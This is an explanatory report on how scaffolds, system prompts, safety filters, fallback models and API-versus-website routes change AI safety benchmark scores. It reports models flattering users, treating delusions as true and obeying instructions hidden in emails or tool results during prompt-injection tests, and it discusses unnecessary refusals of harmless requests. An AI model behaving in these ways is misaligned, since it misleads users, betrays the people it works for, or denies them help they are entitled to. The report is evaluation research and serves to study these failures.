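BBQ, the bias benchmark, contributed 800 multiple-choice questions. A typical question might describe an old man and a young man in a computer shop and ask which of them struggled with the software. The right answer is the young man if the passage says he struggled, or that nobody can tell if the passage doesn't make clear who did. TruthfulQA contributed 817 questions whose wrong options include popular misconceptions.

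Another 500 questions tested sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In each, a user describes their views and asks for the model's opinion, and the model passes if it picks the option that doesn't flatter the user. The last 500 items were requests from two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should answer 375 of them, many of which only look dangerous, and refuse the other 125. A program could score the first three benchmarks by reading the chosen letter, but an AI judge had to score the responses to these requests.

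"Safe" therefore has four meanings in the pooled results, and fewer than 5% of the items ask for something harmful.

The direct condition was a single request to the model, close to a bare API call except that it included the benchmark's instructions as a system prompt. The ReAct scaffold had the model alternate between writing out its reasoning and using a tool. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, the model drafted an answer, a second copy of the model looked for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy had one chance to revise. Map-reduce split each task into smaller questions, sent each question to a separate copy of the model, and used a final call to combine the answers.

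### One extra failure in 14

Models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Under a threshold set beforehand, a change of less than two percentage points in either direction counted as making no practical difference. ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, and the margins of error around both estimates also stayed within that range.

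Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, so sending about 14 questions through it (1 / 0.073 = 13.7) produces one more failure than asking them directly. Medical researchers call this figure the number needed to harm, which is how many patients have to receive a treatment for one more of them to suffer a bad outcome.

The figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, as the changes on each benchmark show (in percentage points, compared with asking directly):

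| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | about 0 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Map-reduce does worst on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which supply most of the questions. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would shrink its average loss to about 5.2 points, or one extra failure per 19 questions.

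Even the gain on XSTest and OR-Bench may not mean the models are safer. Three quarters of those requests are harmless, so a scaffold that makes a model less likely to refuse all kinds of requests will probably raise its score. In the first version of the results, Llama 4 refused 88.1% of the harmful requests when asked directly and only 62.3% under map-reduce.

### How the answer options disappear

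An invented question in the style of TruthfulQA shows what probably goes wrong. It asks how long a goldfish can remember something, and offers (A) about three seconds, (B) about a minute and (C) several months.

The splitting step turns this into smaller questions, such as "How do researchers test memory in fish?" and "What do people say about goldfish and memory?" Both are sensible, but neither includes the three options. One worker describes experiments in which fish learned to expect food. The other, asked what people say, repeats the three-second story. The final call receives the original question and options with the workers' notes, and has to choose a letter. The right answer is among the options, but one of the notes now supports a wrong one, and no worker compared the two answers.

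Among the prompts that were traced, option markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 sent to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 sent to workers.

To test whether losing the options caused the lower scores, the author ran a version of map-reduce that passed the options to every worker. In the first version of the results, which used a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% when asked directly, 75.0% under ordinary map-reduce and 87.5% with the options restored. Restoring them recovered 12.5 of the 14 lost points, or 89% of the drop. GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% of its drop, and Llama 4 did slightly worse with the options than without them. Losing the options seems to explain most of the drop for some models, but splitting up the task probably also lowers scores.

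In the post, the author concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The October revision leaves open how much of the drop the format explains. Either way, the result is weak evidence of how map-reduce would handle an ordinary user's question, since users seldom supply a list of answers. But it does give evaluators a reason not to take scores at face value when they run multiple-choice safety tests through a scaffold.

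### The same question with and without options

The author also tested answer format separately, giving five models 220 items both as multiple choice and as open questions. The share of safe answers was higher for open questions on all three safety benchmarks in this test, rising from 33.7% to 53.3% for sycophancy, from 79.3% to 85.0% for TruthfulQA and from 94.3% to 99.2% for BBQ.

These gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points are as large as many differences between models that a developer might want to report. The BBQ gap is now 4.8 points. It was 16.2 in the post, which put the multiple-choice score at 83.0%.

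Part of each gap may come from the scoring. A program read the letters in the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open ones, and a lenient judge would make open answers look safer. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 85.4% to 76.2% with open answers, so the judge was probably not lenient on every benchmark. But its instructions differed between benchmarks, so it could have been lenient on some. The author's check of 30 open BBQ answers found no undeserved passes, though an AI model did the checking. These results show that format and scorer together affect the score, but not that models behave more safely when they answer in their own words.

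The format test can't explain the map-reduce result by itself, because every call in it received the whole question, including any options.

### When the scoring rule makes the finding

Refusals are hard to score automatically. Many testers search answers for phrases such as "I can't help", which is easy but misclassifies long refusals that include an explanation. The paper compared a keyword method with an AI judge on five exploratory findings, and the keyword method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of them. For example, DeepSeek became 14.2 points more lenient on borderline requests when scored by keywords, but 3.6 points stricter when scored by the judge.

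Scaffolds make this problem worse because they change the style of an answer as well as its content. In a side test, a script that looked for answer letters mistook the pronoun "I" at the start of a long reply for option I. This mistake caused most of a 48-point gap between an agent framework that produced bare letters and one that wrote full sentences. It was found only by reading individual answers next to their scores.

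Results can also depend on how the scoring treats answers that a script can't read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out. Someone running a product might reasonably prefer to count them as unsafe, since an unreadable answer is a failure for the user, but someone testing whether the scaffold makes the model more biased would want to leave them out.

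The AI judge also has weaknesses. When GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of about 200 answers, it agreed with 90% of the original labels, but agreement was only moderate on the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark. This is the only benchmark that relies on a judge or includes harmful requests.

### Opposite effects under one scaffold

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it moved Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions. On the same 500 questions, the share of answers in which Opus resisted flattering the user fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when it answered directly to 32.2% under map-reduce. Llama's share rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. With that many questions, changes this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

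The two models scored 38 points apart on this benchmark when compared directly, but less than three points apart inside map-reduce. A buyer who saw only the map-reduce scores would think the models were almost tied.

An exploratory analysis in the first version of the results suggests a reason. The splitting step sometimes copied the user's political leaning, values or stated opinion into the smaller questions, so workers didn't receive a neutral question. Opus did this on about half of the items and Llama on about a quarter. Opus resisted flattery on 18.7% of the items where it copied the opinion, compared with 46.0% of the rest. The analysis was unplanned and used simple text patterns to detect the copying, so it's best to treat this as a lead.

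The critic's average loss of 0.8 points also combines a loss of 7.6 points on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. An experiment to investigate this kept the structure of a review chain fixed and changed only the wording of the review instructions. The most forceful instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ scores for every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and by 22.0 for Mistral. Equally forceful instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores, by up to 18.7 points in the first version of the results.

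A reviewer told to look for bias may persuade the model to drop a correct answer. For example, if the passage says that the young man struggled with the software, "nobody can tell" is wrong, but it sounds safer. In the first version, the losses were on questions that the passage answered.

Neutral review instructions, used as a placebo, changed BBQ scores by no more than 3.4 points for any model. This is good evidence that the wording, rather than the extra step, caused most of the harm. The evidence isn't fully independent of the main experiment, because all 600 questions in this follow-up also appeared there.

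### What 0.5% and 0.251 mean

The paper also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explains 0.5%. A rough calculation shows that this 0.5% and the one extra failure in 14 describe the same data, so the small percentage doesn't prove that scaffolds hardly matter.

Count each safe answer as 1 and each unsafe answer as 0. If 73.7% of answers are safe, the total variance is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The averages for the four configurations lie 2.3, 1.5 and 1.4 points above that overall figure and 5.1 points below it. Squaring these distances as proportions and averaging them gives about 0.00086, so

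scaffold's share ≈ 0.00086 / 0.194 ≈ 0.4%

which is close to the reported figure. Individual answers vary so much from question to question that even a serious change in the failure rate accounts for a tiny share of the variance. The share also depends on which scaffolds the author happened to include. Three of the four configurations scored almost the same, and a second scaffold like map-reduce would have raised it.

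The benchmark's share is large mainly because some tests are harder to pass than others. When asked directly, models passed 83.5% of the TruthfulQA questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. An overall safety score therefore largely reflects which tests went into it. This doesn't mean that sycophancy is the greater danger, or that developers should worry about benchmarks instead of scaffolds.

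The reliability estimate for that overall score is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Like the formula from Hardy and colleagues, it compares lasting differences between models with variation from the choice of tests and scaffolds. A value of 1 would mean that a different selection of tests and scaffolds would rank the models the same way, and a value of 0 would mean that the ranking gives no information about the models.

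An interval that wide includes both a useless score and a very good one. The post had originally reported a reliability of 0.000 and argued that separate scores for each benchmark were "a mathematical necessity". Neither estimate supports a claim that strong, since even the first one's interval reached 0.752. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to establish whether a combined safety score can work, but a developer would be unwise to base a release decision on this score.

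### Does every configuration need its own test?

The post concludes that testers have to test each model in each configuration, because nobody can predict the direction of an effect from a scaffold's design. The sycophancy results support this well, because nobody could tell from a product's use of map-reduce whether its model had become more or less sycophantic.

The ReAct results are the best reason to doubt that every combination is worth testing. No model's overall score moved by more than 2.8 points, and on three of the four benchmarks the pooled change met the study's standard for no practical difference. If most scaffolds behaved like ReAct, testing every combination would mostly produce noise. The experiment already has close to 96 combinations of model, configuration and benchmark. The smallest have about 500 questions each, so a gap of three or four points in one of them could easily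 be chance.

ReAct's one clear loss, of 5.2 points, was on the benchmark that contains the harmful requests. The loss may be partly due to a configuration error that limited every call to 1,024 tokens. The plan allowed scaffolded calls twice that, and many of Gemini's answers on this benchmark came close to the limit. Even so, ReAct's results would be a poor reason to skip a test of refusals. The critic's results give even less reason to skip tests, since it met the standard on only one benchmark.

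A tester with limited time could begin by reading the prompts the scaffold sends. The largest changes in this experiment came from a scaffold that dropped part of the question and from review instructions about the thing being tested, and both are visible in a log of the prompts. The October revision similarly recommends that developers check how many of the safety instructions reach the last calls in a chain, and test agents in at least one scaffold that breaks tasks apart. Reading the log could help a tester decide which configurations to run first, though a clean log wouldn't prove that a configuration is safe.

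The testing program was built mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, so small choices, such as how to phrase a prompt or read an answer, might have favoured that model. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main finding still holds. The scaffolds were much simpler than those in commercial products. The experiment also left out tests of catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, because publishing the results could reveal new ways to attack models.

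### Scaffolds with real tools

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured how often models complied with harmful requests when placed inside existing scaffolds for scientific work. In the most extreme result, the DrugAgent scaffold raised compliance from 2% to 72%. Other scaffolds left it about the same or lowered it.

A jump of 70 points is far larger than any change in the pooled results above, so we can't use the small averages for ReAct and the critic to predict the effect of scaffolds like DrugAgent. But these scaffolds also add their own tools and instructions, and the comparison can't show which part made the model refuse less often.

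The effect may also depend on how capable the model is. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, changing the scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Weaker models often caused harm whichever scaffold they ran in. A model that behaves safely in some scaffolds has more room to get worse in a bad one, which would also fit the sycophancy scores of Opus and Llama.

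An agent can also look safe because it is bad at its tasks. *V³AST-Bench* guards against this by pairing its safety tasks with versions that check whether the agent can do the work. *ClawsBench* (2026) gave six models office tasks in simulated workspaces, with and without two additions: "skills", which explain how to use particular tools, and a prompt with more general instructions. In a scaffold called OpenClaw, the models completed between 0% and 8% of the tasks without the additions and between 39% and 63% with both. Many of the unassisted runs ended within three steps, which gave the model little chance to do harm.

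Adding the skills made unsafe actions more common, and the general instructions counteracted the increase. With both in place, a version of Claude Opus completed the most tasks but acted unsafely in 23% of the safety tests. GPT-5.4 acted unsafely in 7% and completed only ten percentage points fewer tasks. A tester who compared only the unassisted agent with the finished product would have missed that the skills and instructions had opposite effects on safety.

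## Developers' own tests with and without product instructions

Developers can separate a model from its product more cleanly than outside researchers can, because they can switch off one layer at a time. Anthropic does some of this in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, give many safety results twice, once for the API with no system prompt and once for claude.ai, the company's chat website, with a near-final version of its system prompt.

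Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter filters, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic compared the API and claude.ai without the real-time safeguards it uses in production, so the filters don't affect the results, and the comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the system prompt. However, the API figures come from a setup that ordinary API customers can't buy, because their requests pass through the filters.

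### What claude.ai's instructions change

The September card has figures for both models:

| Test | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: gave no harmful help | 94.67% | 99.53% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Single sensitive but harmless requests: refused | 0% | 0.34% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Conversations about suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% | 69% | 90% |
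| Conversations about child safety: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Conversations about elections: appropriate throughout | 90% | 88% | 91% | 91% |

The single requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the conversations, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, and an older Claude model wrote that user's messages. A conversation fails if it contains even one bad reply. Each subject has its own marking scheme, so scores of 94% for self-harm and 88% for elections don't mean that the model handles self-harm better.

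On single harmful requests, the system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about 11. Opus 5's rate fell by a factor of only 2.5. As a result, Opus 5 looks safer over the API, while Fable 5.1 looks safer on claude.ai, and the margins of error don't overlap in either case. A company choosing a model for its own product could pick the less safe one if it relied on results from the wrong setting.

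Many of the API failures were mild. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and notes that many discouraged drug use. Someone who runs a needle exchange might grade them more leniently, and would then find a smaller benefit from the system prompt.

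The instructions also made both models slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. This increase was much smaller than the gain in safety, but harmless questions are much more common. Suppose a website receives 100 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one. For every 1,000 harmful requests, Fable 5.1's system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 340 unnecessary refusals. That may well be worthwhile, since a refused user can usually rephrase, but a test made up only of harmful requests would not measure the unnecessary refusals.

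### Why long conversations move most

The largest change in the table is the 34-point rise for Fable 5.1 in conversations about self-harm. The margins of error are wide (14 points on the API figure and 7 on the figure with the system prompt), but the ranges do not overlap. For single messages on the same subject, the rate of harmless answers rose only from 99.30% to 100%. A tester who sent only single messages would have concluded that the system prompt made almost no difference.

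A long conversation gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 sometimes help before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosen a limit it had already set. Standing instructions may help because they remain in the model's context at every turn, but the cards contain no experiment confirming this.

Developers also use the instructions to correct known faults. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to stop the model from suggesting self-harm techniques that involve physical discomfort, naming methods and speculating about diagnoses. Before releasing Fable 5.1, it added wording to steer the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user insists that it is. This is a sensible use of test results, but if Anthropic used the same scenarios to find the faults and to measure the repair, the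 improvement for real users is probably smaller than the table suggests.

The child safety results follow a similar pattern. Over the API, the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a question and gave specific detail about grooming tactics, but this happened much less often on claude.ai. Anthropic urges API developers to add comparable instructions, because another company's counselling app or homework helper does not include the claude.ai prompt. For such an app, the API column may be the better guide, unless its developer has written instructions that make the model more or less cautious.

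Scores on conversations about elections didn't improve. Fable 5.1 lost two points and Opus 5 stayed level, while Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, fell from 91% to 87%. The test has only 120 conversations, so two points is two or three conversations, and all these changes could be due to chance. In discussing the results, Anthropic mentions no election instructions like those it wrote for self-harm. The simplest reading is that a system prompt mainly improves the behaviour it addresses.

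### Settings that changed along with the prompt

Thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, confounds the Opus 5 comparison. Users can switch off Opus 5's thinking in the API but not on claude.ai, so Anthropic averaged the API results over both settings and reported the claude.ai results with thinking on. Some of Opus 5's apparent gain from the system prompt may therefore come from thinking. Fable 5.1 always thinks, so its comparison doesn't have this confound.

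An API request with no added text still has default settings, which can change without the tester noticing. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had labelled some of its runs on Claude 5 models "without thinking", but an API change had turned thinking on whenever a request left the setting blank. Gray Swan corrected the mistake for the September card. A wrong label could hide a twofold difference in results. In one of Gray Swan's tests for that card, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 19.47% of the time with thinking and 40.30% without.

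Product results also go out of date, so each score needs a date. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, gave no harmful help on 98.51% of single harmful requests on claude.ai. The September figure for the same model is 99.54%, a drop of about two thirds in the share of failures. Its API score is 96.94% in both cards. Anthropic attributes differences between cards to routine updates of its evaluations. Since only the claude.ai figure changed, a revised system prompt is another possible explanation, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which is right.

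### Tests inside Claude Code

Anthropic also tests how its models respond to malicious requests in Claude Code. The test has 61 requests that the model should refuse, such as writing malware, and 61 that it should help with, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Each model receives every request ten times, with Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt but without any other safeguards the product may have.

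In September, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, seems to go further in the same direction. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often.

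These scores are useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the models in Claude Code. They don't show how Claude Code changes the models' behaviour, because Anthropic reports no matching run without Claude Code's tools and instructions. The general API test, which gave 94.67%, can't serve as that comparison because it uses different requests and a different definition of failure.

Comparing results between the two cards is risky, even for the same test. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests in the July card and 83.6% in the September card. Both cards describe the same number of requests and repetitions and the same kind of setup, and Anthropic attributes the change only to evaluation updates. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% in the September card, which is 6.7 points above Opus 5's September figure but only 1.3 points above its July figure. The date of the test is therefore a confound as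 large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to context.

Claude Code has also at times attached a reminder to the contents of files the model reads, which could affect such a test. The reminder tells the model to consider whether the file is malware and, if so, to analyse it without improving it. Putting this instruction right beside the potentially dangerous material may work better than a general rule thousands of words earlier, but it could also lead the model to treat harmless code as suspicious.

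Anthropic's description of the malicious-use test mentions the tools and the system prompt but not the reminder. The omission could matter when a table compares models tested with the reminder to models tested without it. Suppose a new model refuses 85% of malicious requests without the reminder and an older one refuses 92% with it. The new model looks worse, but the reminder might account for all seven points. To find out, the developer would have to run both models with and without the reminder. It would also need the results on legitimate requests, since a model that the reminder caused to refuse everything would score perfectly on the malicious ones.

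The models ranked differently again when they operated a computer through its screen or a command line. On Anthropic's 112 harmful tasks of this kind, such as gathering data for surveillance, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, the reverse of their order in Claude Code. The interface might explain this, but the tasks also differ, so Opus 5 may simply be better at recognising surveillance than malware.

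The same doubt applies to attacks on the agent itself. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey it. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful attacks in public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success when Fable 5.1 was using a graphical interface. The chance was 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the model called tools directly. Graphical interfaces seem the most vulnerable, but the attacks in each group were written for that group's setting. To measure the effect of the interface alone, a tester would have to use the same task and the same hidden instruction in all three settings.

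### When a different model takes the test

All these comparisons assume that the model named in the table produced the answers, which is not always true for Fable. When Fable 5 launched in June, its filters sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). By default, Claude Code and Anthropic's other applications use this fallback, while the API returns a refusal.

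A safety test contains far more suspicious requests than ordinary use does, so the fallback model can end up handling most of the test. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly ran Fable 5 through a set of realistic hacking tasks soon after its release. O'Reilly told ACS, in *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*, that Fable 5 passed every turn to Opus 4.8, and concluded that the safeguard holds under sustained pressure. The test supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have refused the tasks itself, because Opus 4.8 handled every turn.

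Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep the filters on, and it counts the fallback model's answers in Fable's score. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 9.70% against Fable 5, but in only 2.68% against Opus 5 with thinking. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, had answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5, so both Fable scores mostly measure Opus 4.8 and are weak evidence that Fable is more vulnerable than Opus 5.

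The overall rate is an average of the two models' rates, weighted by how many requests each one answered:

overall = (1 − f) × m + f × b

Here f is the share of requests that the fallback model answered, b is the attack's success rate on those requests, and m is its success rate on the requests that the chosen model answered itself. For Fable 5.1, f was 0.95 and b was 9.77%. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so m was 0. The formula gives 0.95 × 9.77%, or about 9.3%, which matches the reported score apart from rounding.

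These results don't show that Fable 5.1 on its own would have resisted almost everything, because the filter did not choose those 369 requests at random. It held back the ones that looked most like hacking, and the rest may have carried weaker attacks. Gray Swan had also trained its attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have taught it tricks that work on Opus 4.8 in particular. To find out how Fable 5.1 would have handled the flagged requests, Anthropic would have to send it the same ones with the filter off.

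A tester can score a handover in several defensible ways. Counting everything the served system did gives 9.26%, the figure that matters to someone using the product with these filters. Counting only Fable 5.1's own answers gives 0%, but that sample is small and unrepresentative. Treating each handover as a successful block, as a tester might when studying requests for malware, also gives 0%, although hundreds of the handovers in this test ended with an agent obeying an attacker. A score for Fable is hard to interpret without the fallback rate and the scoring rule.

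Fallback does not always raise the attack success rate. On the benchmark of competition attacks, Opus 4.8 took over in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The attack succeeded in one of those 1,653 runs (0.06%), compared with four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled alone (0.07%).

The arrangement can also change with a new release. With Fable 5.2, released in November, Opus 4.8 still answers blocked requests about cybersecurity, but Opus 5 answers those about biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters also blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's had. If a later test finds that Fable 5.2 resists attacks better than Fable 5.1, the new model may be more robust, or it may just be answering more of the questions itself.

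### Is a bare API score a safe lower bound?

A good API score would be enough to clear every product built on the model if products only added protection. Testers sometimes argue that they do, and so defend bare API results as a worst case.

The argument is sound for a filter that can only block. If a model gives harmful answers to a share h of requests, and the filter stops a share s of those answers, users receive harmful answers to h × (1 − s) of requests, which is never more than h. The prompt injection probes in Anthropic's products work roughly like this. They inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in the coding test they cut the attack's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%.

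System prompts don't guarantee this, because they change the answer itself, but the evidence from claude.ai still supports the argument. The September card gives results with and without the system prompt for four models. All four did better with it, both on single harmful requests and in conversations about self-harm and child safety. The few declines, such as those in conversations about elections, are small enough to be due to chance. But Anthropic wrote this prompt partly to correct faults its tests had found, so the results are not evidence about an editor's system prompt that mostly instructs the model to complete the task.

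The coding test is a clear problem for the argument because attacks got through via the safeguard itself. With fallback off, which is the API default, the filter would have refused the flagged requests, stopping both the user's task and the attack. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 continued the task and obeyed the hidden instruction in nearly one in ten flagged requests. A tester using the default API would therefore have seen a safer system than a customer using fallback. Anthropic attributes almost all of Fable 5.1's disadvantage against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to the fallback, and says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

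A scaffold can also make the chosen model behave worse, as DrugAgent and map-reduce did. The lower-bound argument leaves out these cases because it treats everything a product adds as protection, even though products also add tools, documents and instructions to be helpful.

Even where the bound holds, it is often too loose to be very useful. In conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API and 94% of the time on claude.ai. A developer who treated 60% as the product's likely performance might hold back a system that was good enough, or spend months retraining the model to fix a problem that a few sentences in the system prompt had already largely fixed.

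Tests of dangerous abilities pose a different difficulty for the argument, because a low score on them is reassuring. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology tasks to find out how much it could help them. In the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the teams had significant operational problems, which it attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. A clumsy interface can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is, and someone with better tools might get more out of the same model.

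## Outside comparisons of two routes to one named model

Outside researchers can't switch off single layers of a product as Anthropic did, but they can ask the same questions through two routes that share a model's name, such as a chat website and an API, and compare the answers. Anyone who wants to apply an API result to a website needs to know how much those answers differ.

### Sensitive questions on websites and APIs

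Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, put 100 sensitive statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 through both each company's API and chat website. They collected all 400 answers in one week of October 2025. The statements covered subjects including religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and crime, and ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for advice on killing a country's leader.

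Judges then compared the two answers to each statement and decided which was more "moderated". That could mean a refusal, but also a warning, a vaguer answer or a suggestion to look elsewhere. In the remaining pairs, the judges mostly saw no difference:

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
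| Two human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

GPT-4o's figures are shares of pairs, and it classified about 70% of the pairs as showing no difference. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the figures as the rates at which each route moderates its answers.

The researchers collected only one answer per statement from each route, so gaps as small as GPT-4o's could be luck. For ChatGPT, the website was picked 18 times and the API 13 times. If each pick were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time, and one at least as uneven as Gemini's 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight.

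Claude's counts are far too lopsided to be due to chance, but the other judges often disagreed with it. Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On moderation, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 between the judges in the table. Claude and the human annotators gave the same label to only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

Lipphardt and colleagues also used a classifier that graded each answer separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, the rate was lower on the website (78%) than through the API (89%). This difference between the models is not visible in their combined rates of 82% on the website and 58% through the API.

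Disagreement on this scale is common when AI models act as judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on how one judge's instructions were worded. That range is wider than either of the gaps measured with GPT-4o as the judge.

The study also has a problem that better judges would not fix. The researchers began every request with a line telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. They sent this line as the system prompt on the API, but on the websites they had to type it into the message box, so it became part of the user's message, after any system prompt the website adds. If the line makes a model more willing to answer, and has a stronger effect as a system prompt, it could have made the APIs look more permissive than they are.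 The study also did not test the API without a system prompt, and few people begin their messages to a chatbot with a line like this.

All four judges lean the same way on ChatGPT, so its website probably gave more guarded answers than its API under these conditions. The size of the difference is unknown, and for Gemini even the direction is uncertain.

### Flattery and delusions

A website that is more careful than the API with sensitive subjects can still score lower on benchmarks. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They asked every question five times through both the API and the website, switched off memory, opened a new browser session for each run and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other. All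 seven scored lower on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4.

The largest gap was in sycophancy. The test uses posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, along with rewritten versions that reverse who was at fault. A model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions. On average, the systems passed 79.1% of the time through the API and 67.2% on the websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%. GPT 5.3 Instant was the only system that did better on the website, a three-point difference that could be due to chance.

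Anthropic reports in its system cards that claude.ai's system prompt made Claude models safer in conversations about self-harm and child safety, but those improvements may not extend to flattery.

The choice of route can also change which model looks better. On the bias benchmark BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

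Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied longer conversations. They put a simulated user in 14 situations, including belief in a vaccine conspiracy and delusions of grandeur, and ran each for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Research assistants copied every message across by hand for the website conversations. For the API conversations, the researchers used the versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating its website's models, so the two routes should have been as close as an outsider can get them.

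GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. This behaviour included flattering the user and treating a delusion as true. The website version also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website did slightly worse. API results therefore overstated the website's harmful behaviour for GPT-4o and slightly understated it for GPT-5.

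Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample. The human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. A router that OpenAI was testing in ChatGPT at about that time may explain some of the difference, since it could send an emotional message to a stricter model. Kirgis and colleagues note that testers cannot reproduce the router through the API at scale.

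They also found that the results from a single route can change over time as much as they differ between two routes. An earlier benchmark ran the same 14 situations through the GPT-5 API in August 2025, when the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. The model's API name ends in "latest", so OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing the name.

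### Two APIs from one company

Even two APIs from the same company can give different results. In 2025, researchers gave an OpenAI model extra training, known as fine-tuning, to make it write ungrammatically. When they tested it through OpenAI's newer Responses API, only about 10% of its answers contained grammatical errors, so the training seemed to have failed. Through the older Chat Completions API, the same model made errors in almost 90% of its answers.

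The researchers' best guess is that the difference comes from formatting that users never see. Before a request reaches a model, the API turns it into a single sequence with special markers between the parts. The older API labels each part as text, while the newer one distinguishes input text from output text. If these labels become different markers, the model may have learned to write badly only when it sees the old ones. The researchers compare this to a backdoor, in which an apparently irrelevant detail of the prompt triggers a behaviour.

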